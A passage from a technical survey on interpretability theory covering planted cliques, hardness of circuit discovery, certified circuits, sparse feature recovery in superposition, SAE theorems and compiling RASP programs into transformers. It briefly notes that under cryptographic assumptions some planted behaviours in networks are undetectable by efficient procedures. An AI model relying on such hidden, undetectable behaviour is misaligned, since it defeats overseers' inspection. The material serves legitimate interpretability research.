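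So the statement that no fast algorithm finds such a clique is about how running time grows with the size of the graph. A clique of 200 in a million vertices has n^0.38 members. If the graph grew and the clique still had n^0.38 members, the searcher would have to guess more and more of them, and the running time would grow faster than any fixed power of n. In September 2026, Kunisky and Mao knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques that become vanishingly small relative to √n.

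Some planted problems have no such gap between what is possible and what fast algorithms can do. *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures* (Wu and Xu, 2018) discusses graphs of n vertices with two hidden communities of equal size, in which two vertices are joined with probability a/n if they belong to the same community and b/n if they do not. Doing better than a random guess at the communities is possible if (a − b)² > 2(a + b), and fast algorithms can do it whenever this holds. If the inequality is reversed, no algorithm can, however long it runs. For example, a random guess can be beaten when a = 5 and b = 1, where the two sides are 16 and 12, but not when a = 4 and b = 1, where they are 9 and 10.

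### Detection, recovery and certification

Detection means deciding whether a graph contains a planted clique. Recovery means identifying the clique's vertices, and Wu and Xu distinguish several levels of recovery, from doing better than chance to identifying every vertex correctly. Certification means proving that a given object has a stated property.

A planted structure can sometimes be detected even when it can't be recovered. In the graph with a planted clique of 1,000, someone who knew only the total number of edges could correctly guess whether it contained a clique about 64% of the time, but couldn't identify any of the clique's members. For a clique of 200, the success rate falls to about 50.6%. Some planted problems have a range of signal strengths in which detection is easy but recovery appears to be hard. Wein gives the example of a planted group that is more densely connected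 than the rest of the graph but not fully connected.

For cliques, the usual certification task, which Wein calls refutation, is to prove that a graph contains no clique of a given size. Let A be a matrix with entry 1 for each joined pair of vertices, −1 for each unjoined pair and 0 on the diagonal. If the graph has a clique of k vertices, the largest eigenvalue of A is at least k − 1. In a random graph with n vertices, that eigenvalue is about 2√n, or 2,000 for a million vertices. Computing it therefore proves that the graph has no clique much larger than 2,000 vertices. The largest clique has 33 vertices, but no known fast method can prove a bound close to that.

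An algorithm for exact recovery also solves detection, because you can run it and check whether the vertices it returns form a clique. An algorithm for refutation solves detection too. But recovery and refutation don't imply each other. In Wein's example, every vertex of a random graph has d neighbours, and a hidden colouring with k colours gives neighbouring vertices different colours. For large k, partial recovery of the colouring becomes easy when d exceeds k², but refutation becomes easy only when d exceeds 4k².

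The same distinctions apply to interpretability. A test detects a planted rule if it correctly flags the model as containing one. A method recovers a circuit if it lists the right attention heads. A proof certifies a property of a circuit if it shows that the circuit's output stays close to the model's over a range of inputs, whether or not anyone planted the circuit.

### How researchers argue that a problem is hard

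Nobody has proved that finding small planted cliques takes more than polynomial time. A proof would settle whether P equals NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Researchers instead rely on a conjecture, which *Planted Cliques and Quantum Symmetry-Adapted Measurements* (Havlicek, Docter and Khot, 2026) states precisely. The conjecture is that if the clique has n^(½−ε) vertices for some fixed ε between 0 and ½, every polynomial-time algorithm is almost as likely to answer "planted" for graphs without a planted clique as for graphs with one, and the difference shrinks to zero as n grows.

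A reduction is one kind of evidence that other problems are hard. Suppose a fast procedure could turn any graph with a planted clique into a large table of noise containing a block of slightly raised values, without knowing where the clique was. Then a fast algorithm for finding the block could be used to find the clique, so if the clique is hard to find, the block must be too. Wu and Xu explain that the difficult part is making the converted graphs follow almost exactly the distribution for which the block-finding algorithm works. Researchers have constructed such reductions for hidden submatrices, sparse principal component analysis and several forms of community detection.

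Another approach rules out a large family of algorithms directly. Write Y_ij = 1 if vertices i and j are joined and 0 if they are not. The number of edges is ΣY_ij, a polynomial of degree 1, and the number of triangles is ΣY_ij·Y_ik·Y_jk, which has degree 3. For a polynomial f, one compares the average of f on graphs with a clique (P) and without one (Q), relative to how much f varies:

|E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| / max(SD_P[f], SD_Q[f])

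If this ratio grows without limit, f reliably distinguishes the two kinds of graph. In the table above, the column for the total number of edges gives the ratio for the simplest polynomial. Wein reports that if the clique has n^a vertices with a > ½, this polynomial distinguishes them. If a < ½, every polynomial of degree up to nearly (log n)² fails. Polynomials of degree about log n closely approximate many standard algorithms, including those based on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, so these algorithms should fail too. The approach's predictions have matched what the best known algorithms achieve on dozens of planted problems.

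Low-degree polynomials also fail on some problems that other algorithms solve easily. One example uses random equations of the form x_i + x_j + x_k = b, where all values are 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 counts as 0. The right-hand sides come either from a hidden solution or from coin tosses. With n unknowns and a number of equations well above n but well below n^1.5, low-degree polynomials cannot tell the two cases apart, but Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, easily can. Researchers did not regard this as a serious exception because a few wrong equations make Gaussian elimination fail. They conjectured that low-degree polynomials would be a reliable guide to the difficulty of symmetric problems with some noise.

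That conjecture is now known to be false. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) disproved the version that covers slower algorithms, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved the version for polynomial time. Mao constructed random graphs in which every small set of edges looks exactly like coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish them from purely random graphs. Yet an algorithm that computes the rank of a matrix built from the graph recognises them in about n² steps, even after a small fixed fraction of the edges is re-tossed.

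Mao's graphs are artificial. Wein, writing before Mao's result, still regarded low-degree polynomials as a good guide to the usual statistical problems, but conceded that nobody has managed to define which problems those are. The exceptions so far tend to have exact algebraic structure, as do some popular planted mechanisms, such as networks that compute parities or add numbers modulo a prime. If low-degree polynomials failed to find one of these mechanisms, that would be only weak evidence that no fast method could find it.

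### What carries over to neural networks

Someone looking for a clique has only one graph, but a researcher looking for a circuit has every weight of the model and can run it on any input, with any component altered, as often as time allows. Scarce or noisy data is therefore largely no longer a limit. Studies that use only a few hundred prompts still have sampling error, but they can reduce it by running more prompts.

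Even with complete information, several explanations may fit equally well, as with the XOR networks that had tens of thousands of valid interpretations. When only one explanation fits, finding it may still take too long.

Features learned from activations face both limits. An SAE receives a finite sample of activations, and part of each activation may be noise. A simple planted problem of this kind is sparse principal component analysis. The data are random vectors in n dimensions with variance 1 in every direction except a hidden one, where the variance is 1 + β. The hidden direction has only k non-zero entries. According to Wein, a standard eigenvalue test detects it from N samples if

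β√(N/n) > 1

For n = 4,096 and β = 0.5, this means more than 16,384 samples. With fewer, the running time of the best known algorithms grows roughly as exp(k²/n), so they are fast only if k is not much more than √n, which is 64 here. If a method misses the direction, an experimenter should therefore try more data before concluding that the method is at fault. Training an SAE is a harder problem because it involves finding thousands of directions at once, each active on only a few inputs. The relevant bounds for SAEs come from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements.

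None of these thresholds transfers directly to a trained network, because the theorems describe averages over a specified random distribution, such as independent coin tosses, and training does not draw weights from such a distribution. A trained network may have regularities that make a mechanism easier to find than the theory suggests, or redundant copies that make it harder.

The difference can also make a planted test too easy. If an experimenter sets some weights by hand and leaves the rest random, the planted parts may stand out by the size of their weights alone, like the members of the 10,000-vertex clique. A method could then locate the circuit without learning anything about what it computes, and it would not have this clue in a trained network. Experimenters can check for this by ranking components by weight size and seeing how much of the planted circuit the ranking recovers.

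An adversary could also make detection harder. Cryptographic theory shows that, under standard assumptions, no efficient procedure can detect certain planted behaviours.

### The complexity of circuit discovery

For circuits, then, the main theoretical question is about computing time. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) answered it for many versions of the task in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They studied MLPs and treated a circuit as a set of neurons. A sufficient circuit, for example, gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are set to zero. It can be sufficient for one input or for every possible input.

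| Task | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most u neurons that carry the output of another input when patched in | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most u neurons that overlap with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
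| Count the sufficient circuits with at most u neurons | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it cannot do without | Polynomial time | Open |
| Find neurons that are active on one set of inputs and not on another | Polynomial time | Open |

NP-hard tasks are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and NP-complete tasks are NP-hard tasks whose own solutions are easy to check. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve an NP-hard task for every network unless P equals NP. Tasks marked #P-hard ask for the number of solutions and are at least as difficult. Σ₂ᵖ-complete tasks are probably harder than NP-complete ones because even checking an answer is difficult. A researcher can test a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but a network with 100 binary inputs has 2¹⁰⁰ cases to consider if the circuit must work on all of them.

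The problem remains even when the search is restricted to small circuits. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 8 × 10¹² sets of five, and the number rises steeply with set size. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm for finding sufficient circuits can avoid this kind of growth in general, even in shallow networks. They also ruled out several kinds of efficient approximation, including any guaranteed to find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest.

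Finding a sufficient circuit with one indispensable neuron is much easier. Such a circuit is called quasi-minimal, and a binary search can find one. The full network is sufficient and an empty circuit normally is not, so a researcher who removes neurons in a fixed order must reach a point where removing one more breaks the behaviour. Testing the halfway point and then repeatedly halving the remaining range finds such a point in about 10 tests for 1,000 neurons and 20 for a million. However, the other neurons in the circuit may all be superfluous.

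Adolfi and colleagues use this result to explain the mixed record of practical methods. A well-known algorithm by Conmy and colleagues removes components one at a time as long as the behaviour changes little. Because it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to find minimal circuits in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. This would explain why some circuits look convincing but contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

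All the hardness results concern the worst case. They show that any fast algorithm fails on some networks, but not that it fails on trained or planted ones. Finding the largest clique in an arbitrary graph is also NP-hard, yet a planted clique of 10,000 vertices in a graph of a million is easy to find. Kireeva and Bandeira (2025) note in *Average-case complexity in statistical inference* that worst-case predictions are often too pessimistic for typical problems. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but argue that the uneven results of existing methods suggest otherwise. This evidence is indirect, because those methods could also fail for reasons unrelated to complexity, such as unsuitable ablations. No theorem yet gives a threshold for finding circuits in trained networks like the √n threshold for planted cliques.

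Another reason for caution is that the tasks in the table require finding a small circuit that reproduces an output, and the planted circuit may not be the smallest. A method could therefore recover the planted circuit without finding the smallest one, or the reverse.

### Certified circuits

Proving something about a circuit is a different goal from finding the planted one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed algorithms that return circuits with proofs attached. Most circuit-discovery methods compare a circuit with the full model on a sample of inputs, so the two may disagree on inputs that are only slightly different. Hadad and colleagues require agreement over a continuous region. For a circuit C in a network G, an input x, a radius ε and a tolerance δ, the condition is

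‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z within distance ε of x

where f_C and f_G are the outputs of the circuit and the network. To check it, they join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then use a neural network verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's outputs, to bound the difference between the two. A similar construction covers ablation, by proving that the circuit's output stays close to the model's whatever values the excluded components take from inputs in a given region.

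They tested this on four image-recognition tasks, including handwritten digits and traffic signs. Only 9.5–46.5% of the circuits found by a sampling-based search, depending on the task, met the condition throughout the region. All the certified circuits met it, and they were only slightly larger, averaging 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6 for handwritten digits. The certified search took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for sampling.

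Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of minimality, using a toy network whose six parts compute the following functions of two binary inputs:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂ = 0

The network's output is the XOR of all six parts. The duplicates cancel, so it always equals x₂.

| Circuit | Guarantee | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| All six parts | Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts, here v₁, breaks it, but removing v₆ does not |
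| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not |
| v₂, v₄ | Subset-minimal | Removing any combination of parts breaks it |
| v₁ | Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts |

A greedy search that removes one part at a time would drop v₆ and then stop, because removing any one of the other five changes the output. It would miss that v₁ alone is enough. Hadad and colleagues proved that if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, a single greedy pass always reaches a subset-minimal circuit. The toy network violates this condition, since v₁ works alone but v₁ and v₂ together do not. Certifying robustness to changes in both the inputs and the excluded components guarantees the condition, under some further assumptions about the regions.

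The search for the smallest circuit uses blocking sets. A blocking set is a group of parts, at least one of which must be in every working circuit. If the blocking sets found so far are {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, d}, no single part belongs to all three, so a working circuit needs at least two parts. The pair a and b contains a part from each set. If the verifier confirms that this pair works, it is a smallest possible circuit. If not, the search continues with more blocking sets. In the experiments, some greedy circuits matched the lower bound on size given by the blocking sets, which proved that they were as small as possible.

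Even the strongest of these guarantees does not ensure that a method finds the planted structure. In the toy network, 16 of the 64 possible selections of parts compute x₂ perfectly, and five of those are subset-minimal. Suppose the designer had planted the computation in v₂ and v₄ and added the other parts as distractors. The algorithm for the smallest circuit would return v₁ and miss both planted parts. Its proof that v₁ always matches the network, and that no smaller circuit does, would still be valid, because the proof does not depend on which parts the designer planted.

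A planted circuit may also fail certification even when the method works correctly. If the designer included a backup component for reliability, the planted circuit is not minimal, and a correct algorithm will leave the backup out. An experimenter testing a certifying method on a ground-truth model should therefore first try to certify the planted circuit, using the same region and tolerance. If it fails, the planted circuit is not the kind of circuit the method is designed to find. This check is practical only for small models because verifiers cannot yet handle networks the size of current language models.

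## When features in superposition can provably be recovered

Researchers have no threshold for finding circuits in trained networks, but they do have theorems about finding features. The theorems rest on a simple model of superposition:

y = Wz

Here y is an activation with d dimensions, and the code z lists the strengths of n features. The dictionary W is a d × n matrix whose i-th column, w_i, is the direction of feature i. There are more features than dimensions, but at most k are active on any input, so most entries of z are zero.

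The model assumes that features add together. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) gives an example from a vision network, whose activation for a picture of an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of its activations for separate pictures of each. This additivity is approximate in a real network, but an experimenter who generates artificial activations can make it exact.

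Recovering the features involves two problems. The first is finding z for a given activation when W is known. The second is finding W from a large sample of activations. Most theorems cover only one of these problems, but an SAE has to solve both at once, because its encoder estimates z and its decoder estimates W.

### Finding the active features with a known dictionary

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the first problem by representing three colours as directions in a plane. Red is (1, 0), green is (−½, √3/2) and blue is (−½, −√3/2). These directions sum to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours doesn't change the activation. A dark red with strengths (⅓, 0, 0) therefore has the same activation as a salmon pink with strengths (1, ⅔, ⅔). But if at most two colours can be active at once and no strength is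 negative, each activation corresponds to exactly one set of strengths.

In general, an activation has at most one code with k or fewer active features if the spark of the dictionary is greater than 2k. The spark is the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them with nonzero weights is zero. If two different codes with at most k active features gave the same activation, their difference would involve at most 2k features and W would map it to zero, so the spark would be at most 2k. Random directions in d dimensions have a spark of d + 1, the highest possible value, so in 100 dimensions every code with up to 50 active features is unique. The three colours have a spark of 3, which guarantees uniqueness for only one active colour. Codes with two active colours are also unique because the strengths cannot be negative.

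Spark does not tell anyone how to find the code, and it is usually intractable to compute. Coherence is much easier. If all directions have length 1, it is the largest overlap between any two of them:

μ = max |w_i · w_j|, for i ≠ j

Take any m directions. If (m − 1)μ < 1, their overlaps are too small for them to cancel out, so they are independent. Setting m = 2k shows that codes are unique if (2k − 1)μ < 1. This guarantee is weak because directions in a crowded space have to overlap. The Welch bound gives the lowest coherence possible:

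μ ≥ √((n − d) / (d(n − 1)))

For 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, the coherence μ is at least 0.098, so coherence can guarantee uniqueness for at most five active features. With random directions, μ is about 0.5 and the guarantee covers only one active feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) stresses that these limits come from the proof technique, and that stronger properties of the same dictionary can guarantee uniqueness for more active features.

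The main such property is the restricted isometry property (RIP). A dictionary has it for codes with at most s active features if, for some δ below 1,

(1 − δ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Wh‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖h‖²

holds for every such code h. In other words, W nearly preserves the length of sparse codes. Applied to the difference between two codes, with s = 2k, this means that different codes give clearly different activations, so a little noise will not confuse them. The argument from coherence assumes that all overlaps are as large as the largest one and add up, while RIP takes into account that they often cancel.

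Checking RIP for a particular large dictionary is impractical, but random dictionaries have it with high probability if

d ≥ C · k · ln(n/k)

for some constant C. The expression k ln(n/k) is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The number of dimensions therefore only has to keep up with the amount of information in that choice.

If δ is small enough, a standard optimisation finds the code by minimising

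½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

This resembles the training loss of an SAE, but W stays fixed and we solve for h separately for each activation. FISTA, a common algorithm, starts from h = 0 and repeats two steps, usually 100 to 300 times. It first adjusts h to reduce the reconstruction error, then moves every entry towards zero, setting the smallest ones to exactly zero. A feature set to zero in one round can return in a later one.

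*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimated C by running FISTA with the true dictionary on artificial data with 50 to 200 features, 3 to 10 of them active. Recovery became nearly perfect at a C of about 2. In larger tests with up to 10,000 features, FISTA with the true dictionary still reached an MCC of at least 0.95.

### Reading features in a single pass

An SAE encoder works in a single pass. It multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a simple function such as ReLU. A linear readout leaves out the function. Shi and colleagues show how much the function matters with two features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions, so that y = z₁ − z₂. If the features are rarely active together, ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y) recover both almost perfectly. A linear readout explains at most half of the variance of each, because it cannot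 remove the other feature's contribution.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng worked out how many dimensions a linear readout needs if it must estimate every feature to within a fixed error, whichever k features are active. According to Shi and colleagues, the requirement is at least of order (k²/log k) · log(n/k), and order k² log n is enough. It therefore grows roughly with the square of k, while the requirement for optimisation grows roughly in proportion to k. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the two for a million features with 100 active:

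| Method | Formula | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation for each input | k ln(n/k) = 100 × 9.21 | About 920 |
| One linear map | (k²/ln k) · ln(n/k) = (10,000/4.61) × 9.21 | About 20,000 |

The 4,096 dimensions of a typical language model lie between these two figures. Both are rough, because they set the unknown constants to 1. Setting C to 2 doubles the requirement for optimisation to about 1,840 dimensions, still well below 4,096. The figure for the linear map is less certain, because Garg and colleagues proved their lower bound only for k up to the order of log n, and log n is about 14 when n is a million.

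The square of k also comes from demanding success for every possible set of active features, including the unluckiest. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers random directions and asks only for a high probability of success on any one set. Without noise, it is then enough to have

d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2n/δ)

where ε is the permitted error in each strength and δ is now the probability of failure. This requirement is proportional to k, but the constants are large. For a million features with 100 active, an error of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, it comes to about 15,300 dimensions.

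A rough calculation shows that with only 4,096, the readout would mark hundreds of inactive features as active. Suppose all active features have strength 1. Each adds a random amount of typical size 1/√4,096 to every other feature's readout, so 100 of them cause interference of about √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16. Counting a feature as active when its readout exceeds 0.5 finds nearly all of the 100 active features. But 0.5 is only 3.2 standard deviations above zero, so about 690 of the million inactive features will exceed it by chance.

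Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved similar results for a readout with a ReLU,

ReLU(Wᵀy + b)

where every feature is either 0 or 1 and the readout succeeds if its positive entries are exactly the active features. Suppose features fire independently at random, and their directions are evenly spread with low coherence. With a suitable bias b, the readout then succeeds with high probability for an average of up to order d/log n active features. The explicit guarantee is modest. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions and a failure probability of 1%, it covers at most 16 active features on average.

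The limits are lower if the readout must succeed for every set of k features. For dictionaries of random Gaussian directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues guarantee success up to order √(d/log n) and show that it is impossible beyond order √d. Another of their examples makes the difference between typical and worst cases easy to see. It has 50 features in 25 dimensions, arranged so that any two directions overlap by exactly +1/7 or −1/7. With k active features, interference can raise the readout of an inactive feature to k/7 and lower that of an active one to 1 − (k − 1)/7. A threshold can always separate them only if

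k/7 < 1 − (k − 1)/7

which limits k to 3. Yet the same readout correctly identifies a particular set of six active features, because many of the overlaps cancel. Benchmarks that draw their active features at random are closer to the typical case.

### Learning the dictionary

Good reconstruction is not enough to identify an unknown W, for the same reason that it could not separate the speech unit from the music unit. Sparsity rules out most blends of the true features, because a blended code usually has many non-zero entries. Three classical results give conditions under which only the true dictionary remains, or under which an algorithm can find it.

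Hillar and Sommer (2015) proved uniqueness for dictionaries with more features than dimensions. They assume that different k-sparse codes (codes with at most k active features) always give different activations, which is the condition on the spark, and that the sample covers enough combinations of active features. Any dictionary that reproduces the sample with k-sparse codes is then the true one, apart from the order and scale of its directions. The theorem does not provide a fast algorithm. Guarantees of this kind can also require a sample that grows with the number of possible combinations, and there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 features from 3,200.

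Gribonval and Schnass (2010) studied a more practical criterion, the total activity ‖h‖₁ needed to reproduce the sample. They gave conditions under which the true dictionary is a local minimum, meaning that no small change to the dictionary and codes reduces this total. If there are as many features as dimensions, the directions overlap little, and the features fire at random, then a sample size of order n log n is enough for this to hold. An algorithm could still end up in a different local minimum.

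Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) went further with a polynomial-time algorithm that recovers both the dictionary and the codes. They also assume that features are active at random, and they require a square, invertible dictionary. Such a dictionary has exactly as many features as dimensions, which excludes superposition.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested a classical method that also works in superposition, alternating between estimating the codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, its MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training samples to 0.98 with 1,000. With 10,000 features, its MCC fell to about 0.3, even though FISTA with the true dictionary still did very well. They conclude that learning the dictionary is the bottleneck at this scale. But they used only 5,000 samples with 10 active features each, so each feature appeared about five times on average.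 Part of the failure may be due to too little data rather than to the algorithm.

### Theorems about sparse autoencoders

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved that a particular way of training an SAE finds the true directions. They start with conditions under which the dictionary is identifiable even if nobody knows how many features it has:

- Each input has at most a small, fixed number s of active features.
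- Feature strengths are never negative, and a feature's average strength when active is not too small.
- The directions are nearly perpendicular.
- Features rarely fire together. For any two features, the share of one feature's firings on which the other also fires must be far below 1/√n.

Any other dictionary that also satisfies these conditions either has nearly the same directions as the true features or splits some of them into finer ones.

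The requirement that features rarely fire together is strict. In a simulation with 256 features in 48 dimensions, the share of recovered features dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%. The most common feature in SynthSAEBench is active on 40% of inputs, so it is also active on 40% of the inputs where any independent feature fires. That exceeds the limit of 1/√n for any dictionary with n > 6 features.

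Chen and colleagues call their training method bias adaptation. It adjusts each unit's bias so that the unit fires on a small, chosen share p of inputs. The proof covers a simplified version with a fixed negative bias, random Gaussian directions and features of similar frequency. It works as follows:

1. The SAE starts with so many random units that, for every feature, at least one unit points clearly more towards that feature than towards any other.
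2. Because of its negative bias, this unit fires mainly on inputs in which the feature is strong.
3. Each update moves the unit towards a weighted average of those inputs. They have the feature in common, while the contributions of other features largely cancel.
4. After a small number of updates, the unit points almost exactly along the feature.

The theorem requires about n · (1/p)^s units if all active features have equal strength. For 384 features, three active per input and a p of 1%, that means 384 million units. In the simulations, three units per feature or fewer were enough. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the proof's simplifying assumption that every unit learns independently. In ordinary training, once a unit has learned a feature, that feature disappears from the reconstruction error, so the error no longer pushes other units to learn it. The theorem therefore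 shows that SAE training can find features, but not how SAEs of realistic size do so.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead asked what the best possible SAE would recover. Their SAE has no bias or sparsity penalty, and its decoder uses the same weights as its encoder. They also assume that overlapping directions form opposite pairs or polygons. Under these assumptions, the true dictionary achieves the lowest possible loss, but the SAE can still get the codes wrong when several overlapping features are active.

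In one of their examples, three features point to the corners of a triangle, like the three colours, and have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. It could not have recovered the true strengths reliably, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give exactly the same activation, and no decoder can tell which set produced it. But the SAE does not find this sparser code either, so its error reflects both an unavoidable loss of information and a failure of the encoder.

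Cui and colleagues proved full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where inputs with more than one active feature become negligible. In this limit, the solution is also unique if the SAE has as many units as there are features. Most benchmarks are far from this limit. With 3,200 features and an average of 20 active, each feature is inactive on 99.4% of inputs, but if features activate independently, only about four inputs in 100 million have at most one active feature. The theorem does not apply to such data, though an SAE may still succeed on them.

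*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., December 2025) extends the analysis to SAEs whose encoder and decoder have separate weights. It proves that such an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without recovering any feature, for instance if its encoder mixes the features and its decoder reverses the mixing.

Training can also stop before the reconstruction is perfect. In an example from the paper, one unit fires for both of two perpendicular features and outputs their average, while the other unit never fires. The total loss is 1, although 0 is possible. Changing only the decoder does not lower the loss, and neither does changing only the encoder within the same firing pattern. Tang and colleagues call such points spurious partial minima. They proved that if an encoder can divide the features among the units so that at least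 one unit gets several, a spurious partial minimum exists for that division.

This would help explain why practitioners restart units that have stopped firing. Restarting them in an SAE trained on activations from Llama 3.1 8B led to a lower final loss. However, the theorem does not show how often training ends at a spurious minimum, and changing the encoder and decoder together might allow training to escape one.

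Like Cui and colleagues, they need very sparse data. They replace the true loss with a sum over inputs that contain a single feature, and bound the resulting error by

(average number of active features)² × C

where C is now the largest reconstruction error on any input. With one active feature on average, the bound is already as large as the worst possible error, and with 20 it is 400 times as large. The approximation is therefore reliable only if most inputs have no active features at all. The benchmark in the same paper has 1,000 features that are each active on about 1% of inputs, or ten at a time.

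### A solvability check for two benchmark settings

An experimenter can check whether the benchmark has enough dimensions for its features before blaming a method for a low score. The table shows this check for two settings that researchers use to test SAEs (author's calculation), using the C of about 2 that Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured.

| | 100 dimensions | 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
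| Features (n) | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Active features (k) | 20 | 34 |
| k ln(n/k) | 101.5 | 210 |
| Dimensions needed, with C = 2 | 203 | 420 |
| Inside the guaranteed range for reading codes | No | Yes |
| Inactive features flagged by a single-pass readout | About 420 | About 140 |

The last row assumes random directions, active features of strength 1 and a threshold of 0.5. It shows why a benchmark that is solvable in principle can still be difficult for an SAE. In 768 dimensions, FISTA with the true dictionary should recover the codes well, but a single projection onto the true directions would flag about 140 inactive features along with the 34 active ones. A higher threshold would reduce the false positives but miss more of the active features.

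The conclusion for 768 dimensions is also less certain than the table suggests, because the measured value of C comes from random directions and much smaller dictionaries. Correlated features, very uneven strengths or noise could each raise the number of dimensions needed. The conclusion for 100 dimensions hardly depends on C, since even a C of 1 would require slightly more than 100.

Recovery can still be possible in 100 dimensions, even outside the guaranteed range. If the directions are random and there is no noise, the spark is 101, so every code with 20 active features is unique. An exhaustive search would find the code after trying up to 5 × 10⁵¹ combinations. As with the planted clique, the data contain enough information to identify the answer, but the standard fast method is not guaranteed to find it.

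The dictionary may be learnable even if many individual codes cannot be read. Reading a code means identifying all 20 active features from a single activation, while learning a direction can draw on every activation in which the feature appears. In a sample of 10 million, each feature appears about 62,500 times. Suppose a unit already points along the true direction, and its bias is so negative that it fires only when its readout exceeds 1.3. It fires on only about a quarter of the feature's appearances, but the feature is present in nearly half of its firings, compared with 0.6% of all inputs. That is far too unreliable for reading codes, but learning only requires the average of thousands of such inputs, in which the contributions of other features tend to cancel. The proof by Chen and colleagues relies on the same effect, although its conditions are stricter.

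Some inputs may also be easier than average. If features fire independently, about 0.2% of inputs have eight or fewer active features. With C = 2, eight active features need about 96 dimensions, so these inputs fall inside the guaranteed range. In a sample of 100 million activations, each feature would appear in nearly 500 of these easier inputs. They would not be labeled in advance, but activations with fewer active features tend to have smaller norms. If the benchmark always activates exactly 20 features, it contains no such inputs.

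None of this proves that a fast algorithm can learn the dictionary in 100 dimensions, but two oracle baselines can help an experimenter investigate. Running FISTA with the true dictionary shows how well the codes can be recovered, and therefore how much of a low F1 is due to the benchmark. Training an SAE initialised at the true dictionary shows whether its directions stay there. If they drift away, a different dictionary has a lower training loss, and a better starting point or a longer run is unlikely to help. If they stay, the true dictionary is at least a stable solution, and the difficulty is reaching it from a random start.

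## Building small transformers with known circuits

Artificial activations are enough to test whether a method finds features, but a circuit exists only in a network that computes something. Testing circuit discovery therefore requires a whole transformer in which the experimenter knows what each attention head and MLP does. One way to get such a model is to compile a program directly into its weights. Another is to train a network with a loss that pushes it to implement a chosen circuit, which gives more natural weights but less certainty that the circuit is there.

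### A programming language for transformers

Choosing thousands of weights by hand is only practical with some kind of shorthand. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced one called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The main type of variable in a RASP program is a sequence with one value per input token. RASP has two built-in sequences, `tokens` for the input and `indices` for the positions. For the input "hello", `tokens` is h, e, l, l, o and `indices` is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

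Programs build new sequences from old ones. Elementwise operations work on each position separately, as an MLP does. For example, `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Two other operations, `select` and `aggregate`, together act like an attention head and move information between positions. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. It returns the second type of variable, a selector, which is a grid with one entry for each pair. `aggregate` then gives each position the average of the values at the positions marked for it.

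RASP has the same limits as the transformer architecture. For example, a program cannot repeat a step until some condition holds, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for sorting, counting and checking several kinds of brackets. They also trained a two-layer transformer on one of the counting tasks, using both the program's outputs and its attention patterns as targets. It reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns much like the program's. Gradient descent can therefore learn at least some RASP solutions when it is also trained on their attention patterns.

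The following program computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second lets each position look at itself and everything before it, and the third averages the marks over those positions. On the input "x a c x", the program gives:

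| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions averaged | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

### From program to weights

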